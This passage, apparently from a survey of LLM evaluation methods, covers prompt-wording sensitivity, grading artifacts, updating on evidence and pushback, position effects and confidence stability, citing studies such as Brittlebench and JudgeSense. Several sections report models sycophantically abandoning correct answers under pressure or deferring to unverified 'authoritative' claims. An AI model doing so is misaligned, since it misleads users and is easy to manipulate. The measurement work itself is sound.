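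In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%, 60% and 70% on a 77-question law school admission test with three different prompts, a statistically significant difference. On 1,037 questions from other editions of the test, the model scored 63%, 62% and 63% with the same three prompts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built the repeat-run control into *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items and compared each judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement when the wording stayed the same. These are some of the results for rating the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5:

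| Judge | Same wording | Different wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −33.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | −18.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 83.2% | −7.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the lowest agreement across wordings, but most of its disagreement also appears when the same wording is repeated. The small difference between the two agreement rates does not prove that the model is robust to rewording, because when a judge often disagrees with itself, rewording can lower its agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where agreement on the same wording is below 90%. In a pilot, one wrong sampling setting had lowered this agreement to 86% and hidden the entire effect of rewording.

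Across the judges that met this standard, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence ratings, 6 on factual accuracy, and 3 to 5 on choosing between two passages or answers. A verdict can change more easily on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, but coherence still showed the largest loss when the team reduced the scale to two levels.

Repeats show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but a tester who wants to blame a change on one particular feature of the text also needs to compare it with other small edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the gender swap had about the same effect as another small edit. When the team applied such baselines to an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120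 tests remained significant. The same approach can detect a real effect, since it found clear gender bias in a task where models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

### When the grader causes the difference

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that many reports of prompt sensitivity result from rigid grading. A common shortcut for multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities the model gives the options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% over 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model graded them, the standard deviation was half a point.

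Model rankings also became steadier. For four open models on the same questions, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, but on GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On competition mathematics, grading with software that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as steady as grading with a model.

This is good evidence that bad grading can create large swings in accuracy, but it doesn't show that models are unaffected by wording. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 prompts. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. The averages were steady partly because changes on single questions cancelled out, as in the 100-item example. Using a language model as the grader also adds the grader's sensitivity to its instructions, which *JudgeSense* measures.

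### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October. They applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA:

- **Words:** typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces
- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt
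- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewriting

They tested eight models, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. The table shows the loss from the most harmful change in each group when the prompt contained no worked examples. Losses are in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

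| Model | Words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline loss of about 21% comes from the bottom row. Quotation marks around the prompt roughly halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, they lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B even more, by 27 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU from typos alone and 4.3 points on average over the six benchmarks. Runs of extra spaces lowered its accuracy more than typos did.

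By default, the typo program selected each word with a probability of 50%, and then each character in a selected word with the same probability. Few people make that many typos, so the losses in the first column are results of a stress test and give little evidence of how ordinary typos would affect scores. Paraphrases are closer to normal use, and GPT-5 was the only model in the table that lost a point or more when prompts were paraphrased. Its loss varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

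On HumanEval's programming problems, changes to words reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 48% to 2%. The models copied misplaced spaces from the altered problems into their programs, writing names like `numbe r`, so the code would not run. A space inside a name changes its meaning in code, so this result is better treated as a failure to check that the changes preserved meaning than as evidence on robustness.

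Romanou and colleagues also calculated the share of variance attributed to wording. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so the figure includes any instability between runs, and they rightly call it an upper bound. The bound can be very loose. With the original and 15 changed versions of each item, model B would have a share of about 94%, even though wording has no effect on that model.

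The share is also hard to compare across benchmarks. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA, which the team takes as a sign that models have reached similar levels of knowledge there and now differ mainly in robustness. This explanation fits GPQA poorly because GPQA is the hardest of the six benchmarks, and models that guess at many of its questions would also produce a high share.

**Rankings.** A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Line breaks had the largest effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.63 between the old and new orders, about the same as when one of six models moves three places. Spaces around punctuation gave 0.91, close to the 0.94 produced by swapping two neighbours. Models with nearly equal scores may also swap places when a tester repeats the same prompt, but the study did not include repeats, so we can't tell how often this happens.

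Reasoning before the answer helped only a little. Averaged over three kinds of damage to words, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar for the older GPT-4o. On 100 school mathematics problems, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, but typos then lowered it to 70%.

### SCORE

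*SCORE* tested nine open models from 2024 on competition mathematics and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and the exam collection AGIEval. Nalbandyan and colleagues varied the prompt and the order of the options. They also varied the random seed while keeping everything else fixed.

Their summary reports accuracy swings of up to 10% from paraphrased prompts on MMLU-Pro and 6.1% from reordered options on AGIEval. The detailed results include larger swings. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by up to 15 points between prompts, even without the single-letter prompt, and reordering the options moved Mistral Nemo 12B by 29 points on AGIEval. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so chance alone would produce a spread of little more than 1 point between ten prompts.

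Nalbandyan and colleagues reordered the answers so that every right answer in a run had the same letter, first A, then B, and so on. A model with a preference for B then does well in the B run and badly in the others. This exposes a preference well, but it exaggerates the effect on a normal test, where the right answers are spread over all the letters.

The runs with different seeds provide a rough repeat-run control. The table shows how often two runs gave the same answer on MMLU-Pro:

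| Model | Different prompts | Different option order | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.1% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

The two smallest models were about equally consistent across prompts, but for different reasons. When only the seed changed, Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as inconsistent as it was across prompts, while Qwen2 7B was very stable. The comparison is only rough because the seed runs used a temperature of 0.7 and the other runs probably used no random sampling. The first column also seems to include the single-letter prompt, which would lower its figures.

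### Are newer models less sensitive?

Early studies found large effects. Sadrieh recounts that Sclar and colleagues, in work first published in 2023, saw gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. In 2024, Cao and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's accuracy was 9% with the worst prompts and 45 points higher with the best. Larger Llama 2 models were no steadier than smaller ones.

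Recent models do much better on ordinary rewording. Ku gave eight reasoning models a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt that assigned an expert role, and one that allowed only a letter as the reply. Across the 1,037 questions, changing the prompt shifted the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by no more than 0.2 points each, and Ku showed statistically that any true difference between prompts was below 2 points. Shuffling the options had no meaningful effect either. The letter-only prompt may have done no harm because these models reason before replying.

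Part of this improvement reflects higher accuracy. GPT-5 got almost 99% of the questions right with every prompt, so correctness could have changed between two prompts on at most 2.8% of them. In a related result from 132,000 prompt variants, Xie and colleagues found that instructions a model answered well on average also had less variable scores. They call this a scaling law, but scores near the top of a 100-point scale have little room to vary. Separating robustness from accuracy would require comparing old and new models on items that are about equally hard for both.

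The *JudgeSense* results are also a reason not to treat the problem as solved. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 lost far less agreement on coherence ratings than Llama 3 8B did, but Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18 points. New wording probably seldom changes a strong model's average score on questions with clear answers, but badly damaged text and subjective ratings still seem to cause problems.

### One prompt, the average or the worst case

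Testing with a single fixed prompt takes little computation and makes results easy to reproduce, but the prompt may suit one model better than another. It is the right choice for a developer whose product will always use that prompt, though the test should still vary the part that users write.

The average over many wordings is a better guide for a public chatbot if the wordings resemble what its users type. Estimating it need not take more runs, because the tester can give each item one wording chosen at random. Measuring flips takes more runs, since each item needs at least two wordings and repeats of both, but a sample of the items may be enough.

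Worst-case accuracy is useful where a failure for any group of users would be serious. But it falls as the tester tries more wordings, even if the wording has no real effect. On a 100-item test, model B's lowest score would be about 74% with ten wordings and 70% with a hundred. The tester should therefore state the number of wordings and run the worst one again.

The worst prompt overall is also not the worst one for every question, so Sadrieh prefers to measure variation within each example. For most comparisons of models, the average accuracy, the spread and the excess flip rate together give a fairer picture than the worst prompt alone. If every answer matters, the share of items answered correctly in every wording is the stricter test. In the 100-item example, that share is 70%, not 80%.

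## Evidence, distraction and pushback in the context

When a tester only rewords a question, any change in the answer counts against the model. But some new material in the input should change the answer, so the tester must decide beforehand how a good answerer would respond. Suppose a traveller asks when the last train home leaves, and the model replies 23:10.

| Added material | Example | Good response |
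|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | A timetable that gives 23:40 | Move towards 23:40, as far as the timetable deserves |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph on the station's architecture | No change |
| Pushback without evidence | "Are you sure?" | Check again, and keep the answer unless the check finds a mistake |
| A relevant fact in a long input | The timetable on page 3 or page 80 of a document | The same answer wherever the timetable is |

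### Two updating rates

A single sensitivity figure, such as the share of answers that change, can't separate good responses from bad ones, for example when half the items in a test contain evidence that should change the answer and the other half contain nothing that should.

| Hypothetical model | Changes when it should | Changes when it should not | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its context | 0% | 0% | 0% |
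| Follows any suggestion | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Selective | 85% | 5% | 45% |
| Indiscriminate | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The model that ignores its context looks perfectly stable, and the last two models look identical. Separating them takes two rates:

- **Warranted updating** = share of items on which the model moves to the answer that the evidence supports, out of the items where the evidence calls for a new answer
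- **Unwarranted updating** = share of items on which the answer changes, out of the items where the added material gives no reason for a change

The tester should publish both rates, for example as "85% / 5%", with the number of items behind each. Subtracting one from the other would give the first two models the same score of zero, although one never changes its answer and the other nearly always does. Both rates also need a control run without the added material, for the same reason that tests of rewording need repeats.

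In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models for both useful updating and giving in to pressure. They gave models a reference note after wrong answers and put pressure on them after right ones. Qwen3 8B corrected 54% of its wrong answers and abandoned 17% of its right ones. Llama 3.2 3B corrected 64% but abandoned 74%, so a test of useful updating alone would have ranked Llama higher.

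Measuring both warranted and unwarranted updating also reveals a side effect of training models to stand firm. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, unwarranted updating fell by 33 points, but warranted updating fell by 54. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly reports that an intervention called pruning reduced both helpful and harmful answer changes in nearly every condition. Both interventions would have looked successful to a developer who tracked only the harmful changes.

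### A case with a known right response

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a two-way question, and a source that is right on 70% of such questions disagrees. The source's errors are independent of the model's. Out of 100 such questions, the model is right on 80, and the source contradicts it on 30% of those, or 24. The model is wrong on the other 20, and the source contradicts it on 70% of those, or 14. The model is therefore right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%.

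Bayes' rule gives the same result for any confidence *c* and source accuracy *a*:

confidence after disagreement = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

For a model that starts at 80%:

| Accuracy of the source | Confidence if it disagrees | Confidence if it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% |

When a source disagrees with the model, the model should change its answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the model is 80% confident and the source is right 70% of the time, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%. A test that records only changes of answer would miss errors in this adjustment, since a model that stays at 80% and one that drops to 51% would both pass.

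The result depends heavily on the model and the source making errors independently. Suppose instead that the source misses all 20 questions that the model misses, plus 10 others. It is still right 70% of the time, but the two now disagree only on those 10, and the model is right on every one. The model's confidence should then rise to 100% when the source disagrees.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran a test much like this example. Models chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw the answer of a fictitious adviser with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The team measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities and compared the change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires. A drop from 80% to 40% after a 70% accurate adviser disagrees is 2.4 times as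 large as Bayes' rule requires.

The models, which included Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same data as the models, which suggests that they shared errors. If so, disagreement should have mattered less than the formula implies, and the overreaction was probably larger than measured.

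Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 33% when that answer was hidden. Testers therefore need to report whether the model could see its earlier answer.

### How far probabilities move

Everyday evidence rarely comes with a stated accuracy, but the tester may still know which way it should push. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, and news of a water festival nearby should make rain less likely. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used 240 such scenarios, each with one sentence that strengthens a conclusion and one that weakens it. The measure was

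directional movement = (probability after the strengthening sentence − probability after the weakening one) / 2

A model that ignores both sentences scores 0. All 15 configurations, including ones built on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15.

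Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is sensible, but that cannot explain why, in several configurations, the hearsay wording also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often. The study also does not establish whether any model moved its probability far enough, because the people who labelled the scenarios recorded only the direction in which it should move.

Models asked to state a single probability often chose 0% or 100%, and a model that starts at 100% cannot rise in response to supporting evidence. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them made these extreme answers less common in every configuration, by 7 to 39 percentage points, but the averages usually moved less in response to the evidence than single estimates did.

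### "Are you sure?"

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, present a benchmark for pushback together with results for four models. Each model answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", in separate conversations that started from the same answer. The counts they published give these rates:

| Model | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost |
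|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% | 1% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 7% | 16% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 54% | 16% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 8% | 14% | 19% |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers after a mild question but under a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern. A benchmark that used only one of the two replies would have found a serious problem in one model and largely missed the other's.

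Some of these rates are based on few questions. Gemini 3 Pro got only 31 questions wrong at first, so its 23% is 7 answers. Saadat and Nemzer also don't describe a control with a neutral second message, so an unknown part of each rate is ordinary variation between runs.

Their summary score is less useful than their counts because it only averages the accuracies before and after the challenge. A model gets 2 points for a question if both answers are right, 1 if only one is and 0 if neither is, and the total is rescaled to 100. GPT-5.2 scored 50 under "Are you sure?", as would a model that got half the questions right and never changed an answer.

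Newer models still differ widely in how they respond to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation had a control that was identical except for leaving out the user's pushback. Their main test used 240 short moral scenarios, so it measured changes in the models' answers rather than errors.

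Opposing opinions and bare challenges affected different models. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of about zero. Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed under either.

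The choice of questions mattered as much as the wording. Opinions had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. A tester can therefore raise or lower a model's score by including more or fewer borderline questions.

On arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang could check which answers were right, the models changed their answers for very different reasons. Under several kinds of pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation in writing, and it gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Haiku also changed up to 26% of its answers on longer calculations in the control, so a raw count of changes would overstate the user's influence.

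### Objections that name an answer

An objection can name an alternative answer or leave the model to find one. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, compared objections made before the model answered with objections made afterward, but in its milder versions only the early objections named an answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that this comparison therefore mixed the effect of timing with the effect of naming an answer. In tests on three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an answer, the early ones did less harm in three of five tests, the opposite of what SycEval had reported.

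The same problem affects Ma and colleagues' rates. They define pressure as disagreement without new information, but their test message also suggested a wrong answer, so their rates aren't comparable with rates from a plain "Are you sure?".

*Not One Belief* separates the objection from the answer it contains. Qwen2.5 7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong before the user replied:

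| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0% | 4% |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 15% | 60% |
| States the correct answer | 70% | 8% |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1% | 65% |

This model followed true and false suggestions at nearly the same rate, so a tester who supplied only true corrections would have concluded that it responds well to correction.

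### Repeating a claim

Repeating a claim adds no evidence, so a model should respond to the thousandth repetition as it did to the first. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated a claim up to 1,000 times in prompts to six open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many repetitions, and others never changed.

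They also proved that the effect of repeating a claim must level off. A transformer, the design behind these models, combines earlier text by taking weighted averages. Once the repeated claim dominates an average, further copies hardly alter it. The model's preference between the two answers therefore approaches a limit, which depends on the question and the model. The model switches to the repeated claim only if that limit favours it. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and no random choice of tokens.

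Hu and colleagues estimated this limit from the model's internal activations and used it to predict whether each answer would change. The predictions were right in 80% to 86% of cases on average, but they required running the model on the heavily repeated text first. The published scores also imply that, for five of the six models, less than a tenth of all cases were correct predictions that an answer would stay the same. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that the method can identify answers that will change than that it can identify those that won't.

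### Irrelevant text

A distractor can be unrelated to the question, be on the same topic but unhelpful, or look like an answer (for example, the departure time of a different train). These types make the test increasingly difficult, so the tester should report the results for each type separately. The tester also needs a version of the item with no added text, and the distractor must not contradict or supply the answer.

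Shi and colleagues (2023) showed that an irrelevant sentence could make models of that time fail school mathematics problems. Text with no connection to the question may do little harm to a newer model. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) added a wrong hint to multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5 27B almost always got right without it. Following the hint with sentences about fog, tomatoes and soup reduced errors by 4 to 7 points, perhaps because they diluted the hint. Ni did not test the unrelated sentences without the hint.

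Text seems riskier when it is on the question's topic. *Not One Belief* gave four open models a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. When the sentence did not contain the answer, it corrected at most 16% of persistent errors and changed up to 70% of right answers to wrong ones. But the prompt presented the sentence as a retrieved note, so a model could reasonably have treated it as a hint.

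Other features of a text also affect whether a model uses it. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. In two of their three datasets, the supplied text contradicted common knowledge, so an answer that matched the text must have come from it. For each feature, they computed an AUROC, which here is the chance that a text the model followed had more of that feature than a text it did not follow.

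The first stage of instruction tuning made all the models more likely to follow texts that read fluently and shared words with the question. According to the detailed results, it also made them favour shorter texts, although the paper's abstract says longer ones. Later training on human or machine preferences removed these tendencies in one model but made another favour shared words even more, apparently because the training data differed. The texts were not matched in other respects, so short ones may have been easier to use for reasons besides length. Even so, a distractor that repeats the question's words is probably a harder test than a random paragraph.

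### Position in the input

Position can matter even in a prompt of a few hundred words. Ni placed the same wrong hint before the question or after the answer options. A bare hint ("The answer is B") caused errors on 22% of questions when it came after the options and on 11% when it was in the system message, the developer's instructions at the start. With a persuasive false argument attached, the hint caused the most errors just before the question (67%) and the fewest after the options (40%). Moving the text from the system message to the start of the user's message, which kept it before the question, made a difference of only a few percentage points. These results come from one model, but the opposite patterns for bare hints and arguments also appeared with an independently written prompt.

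The usual test for long inputs places one relevant fact at different positions within many pages of other text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models of the time used facts at the beginning or end better than facts in the middle. That pattern may not hold for current models, which developers train on much longer inputs, so each model needs its own test.

The tester should ask about invented facts, so that the model can't answer from memory, and include two controls, one with the fact on its own and one with the long text but no fact. The share of the fact's benefit that survives at a given position is then

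retained benefit = (accuracy at that position − accuracy without the fact) / (accuracy with the fact alone − accuracy without the fact)

Suppose a model scores 95% when given only the relevant fact and 20% by guessing without it. In a 300-page input, it scores 92% with the fact at the start, 74% with it in the middle and 93% with it at the end. It therefore retains 96%, 72% and 97% of the 75-point benefit of having the fact, so the problem is the middle position. If it retained 72% at all three positions, the problem would be the input's length, and moving the important page to the front wouldn't help.

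### How much trust is right

The Bayes example was easy because it gave the source's accuracy. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) used a prompt without that information, only "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Seven of eight models changed 45% to 88% of their right answers on trivia questions. Most models were less affected when the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Neither prompt increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers.

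Whether the seven models behaved badly depends on how reliable sources labeled "verified" are. If a source is right 99% of the time, a model with 90% confidence in its answer to a two-way question should defer when the source disagrees, because its confidence in that answer should fall to 8%. But anyone can type the word "verified" on a web page, and a model that defers to the label is easy to manipulate. Gemini's resistance is also hard to judge from incorrect notes alone, because a model that ignores every source would get the same result.

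Ma and colleagues found that all four models they tested corrected fewer errors when the evidence came as the user's own claim than when it came as a reference note. This may be appropriate or a flaw, depending on how reliable the user is.

An objection can be evidence even if it gives no reasons. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the model's confidence in an answer was 80%, an objection should lower it to 40%. If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, it should stay at 80%. Pushback benchmarks challenge every answer, which makes the challenge uninformative, but the model can't detect this from a single conversation.

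A fairer test would state the source's accuracy in the prompt and make the source right exactly that often. Suppose a model answers a set of two-way questions, half with 100% confidence and half with 60%, and is right at those rates. A source that is right 70% of the time on each half also answers every question. Ignoring the source gives 80% accuracy, and always following it gives 70%. Following it only on the uncertain half gives 85%, so the test rewards a model for using the source only when the source is more likely to be right than the model is.

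## Whether confidence holds up across runs and wordings

A model can be perfectly calibrated in each of two wordings and still give the same answer very different confidence in each. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in two wordings. The answers stay the same, but the confidence is always either 0.9 or 0.5:

| Confidence in the two wordings | Items | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in both | 25 | 25 |
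| 0.9 in the first, 0.5 in the second | 25 | 20 |
| 0.5 in the first, 0.9 in the second | 25 | 20 |
| 0.5 in both | 25 | 5 |

With either wording, the model gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, 45 of them right, and 50 at 0.5 confidence, 25 of them right. ECE is therefore 0 both times. But a user who acts on answers above 0.8 and checks the rest would treat half of the 100 answers differently depending on the wording.

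### What the swings cost

The Brier score registers these swings. If a model gives the same answer in *m* wordings, with confidences *p*₁ to *p*_m that average *p̄*, then

(1/*m*) × Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + (1/*m*) × Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)²

The average Brier score over the wordings equals the Brier score of the average confidence *p̄* plus the variance of the individual confidences *p*ⱼ. This follows from writing each error *p*ⱼ − *y* as (*p̄* − *y*) + (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*), squaring it and averaging over the wordings. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

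A right answer given once at 0.9 confidence and once at 0.5 gets Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average confidence of 0.7 would score 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two confidence values. Over the 100 questions, the average Brier score is 0.17, of which 0.02 is variance.

Averaging the confidence over wordings removes the variance and lowers the Brier score to 0.15. But the averages are no longer calibrated in this example, because answers averaging 0.7 are right 80% of the time and those averaging 0.5 are right 20% of the time. The averages rank the answers better, but a developer would have to recalibrate them.

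*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 for models whose predictions are averaged. The proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) allows unequal weights, so a tester can give common wordings more weight than rare ones.

The variance can be calculated without an answer key, but a low variance doesn't guarantee quality. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence under every wording of the question has a variance of 0 and a Brier score of 0.98.

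**When the answer changes too.** The identity needs a single outcome *y*. If the model says Canberra at 0.9 in one wording and Sydney at 0.5 in another, the two figures refer to different answers, and their average is not confidence in anything. The general formula is

average Brier score = (*p̄* − *ȳ*)² + var(*p*) + var(*y*) − 2 cov(*p*, *y*)

The last term improves the score when confidence rises and falls with correctness. Here the average score is again 0.13, but a model that reported 0.7 both times would get a worse score of 0.29, so the change in confidence now helps. A tester can isolate the effect of wording by fixing one answer, such as Canberra, and asking for the model's confidence in it every time.

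### How far wording moves the figure

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects the confidence that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash report in their answers to 99 trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again, once by paraphrasing the request and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Confidence scores moved by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

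A difference of 0.084 between two requests adds only 0.0018 to the average Brier score. Differences of this size therefore barely affect a benchmark result, even when they change one decision in eleven. Meyer and colleagues don't describe repeating the original request, and Sonnet ran at its default temperature, so some of the differences in its output may be ordinary variation between runs.

With larger changes of format, a model's confidence measurements can be almost unrelated. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had five small Qwen2.5 models express confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. They set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats in advance, but the actual values were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

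One reason is that 87% of the confidence numbers were 90 or higher, so they varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. But the formats also gave contradictory results. A wrong answer lost 2 points and a right one earned 1, so a model should have answered whenever its confidence was above 67%. Yet the models declined to answer 27% of the items on which they reported confidence of 90 or more.

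Some rewordings produce no usable confidence figure. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one paraphrase made Mistral 7B's stated confidence unreadable to the grading software on nearly every item in three of five datasets. Where the software could read the figures, average confidence was still 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and every model remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead.

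### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026) proposes three measures of how confidence responds to language. None needs an answer key, because they compare a model's answers only with each other:

- **Robustness** = 1 − the standard deviation of confidence over reworded instructions that lead to the same answer
- **Stability** = 1 − the standard deviation of confidence over repeated answers with the same meaning
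- **Sensitivity** = |*D*(common, rare) − *D*(common, common)|

The tester averages each measure over all questions. "Common" is the largest group of answers with the same meaning, "rare" is the smallest, and *D* is the average absolute difference in confidence between members of two groups. Suppose a model answers Canberra three times, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and Sydney once, with confidence 0.4. Stability is 0.92. The average difference in confidence is 0.40 between the two groups and 0.09 within the Canberra group, so sensitivity is 0.31.

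The team tested ten confidence methods on 11 models of the GPT-4o generation, using 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. It excluded agreement between runs because the measures themselves depend on comparing several answers. These are results for seven methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions, averaged over the models:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
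| Token probabilities | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probe after the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

All the methods were robust and stable, but none was very sensitive. The probe after the question reads the model's internal state before there is an answer, so its confidence score can't depend on the answer. It still had the best average rank across the team's six measures. Stated confidence looks steady here partly because the team reworded the instruction to answer but not the request for confidence.

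The new measures add information. Rankings by sensitivity and by AUROC had a correlation of only 0.26, while rankings by ECE and by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.64. Larger models did slightly better, but not with every method.

Sensitivity has two weaknesses as a score. It ignores direction, so a method that is more confident in the wrong answer, Sydney, than in the right one, Canberra, can score as well as a method that does the reverse. Noise also raises it. In the team's simulation, an estimator that reported 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the question's difficulty, scored 0.18, about the same as token probabilities in the table. Its stability score of 0.72 revealed the noise, so sensitivity and stability should always be reported together.

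A sensitivity of 1 is also the wrong target. If the true chances of being right are 0.7 for the common answer and 0.2 for the rare one, a forecaster who reports those chances has a sensitivity of 0.5.

### Which rules of probability the figures break

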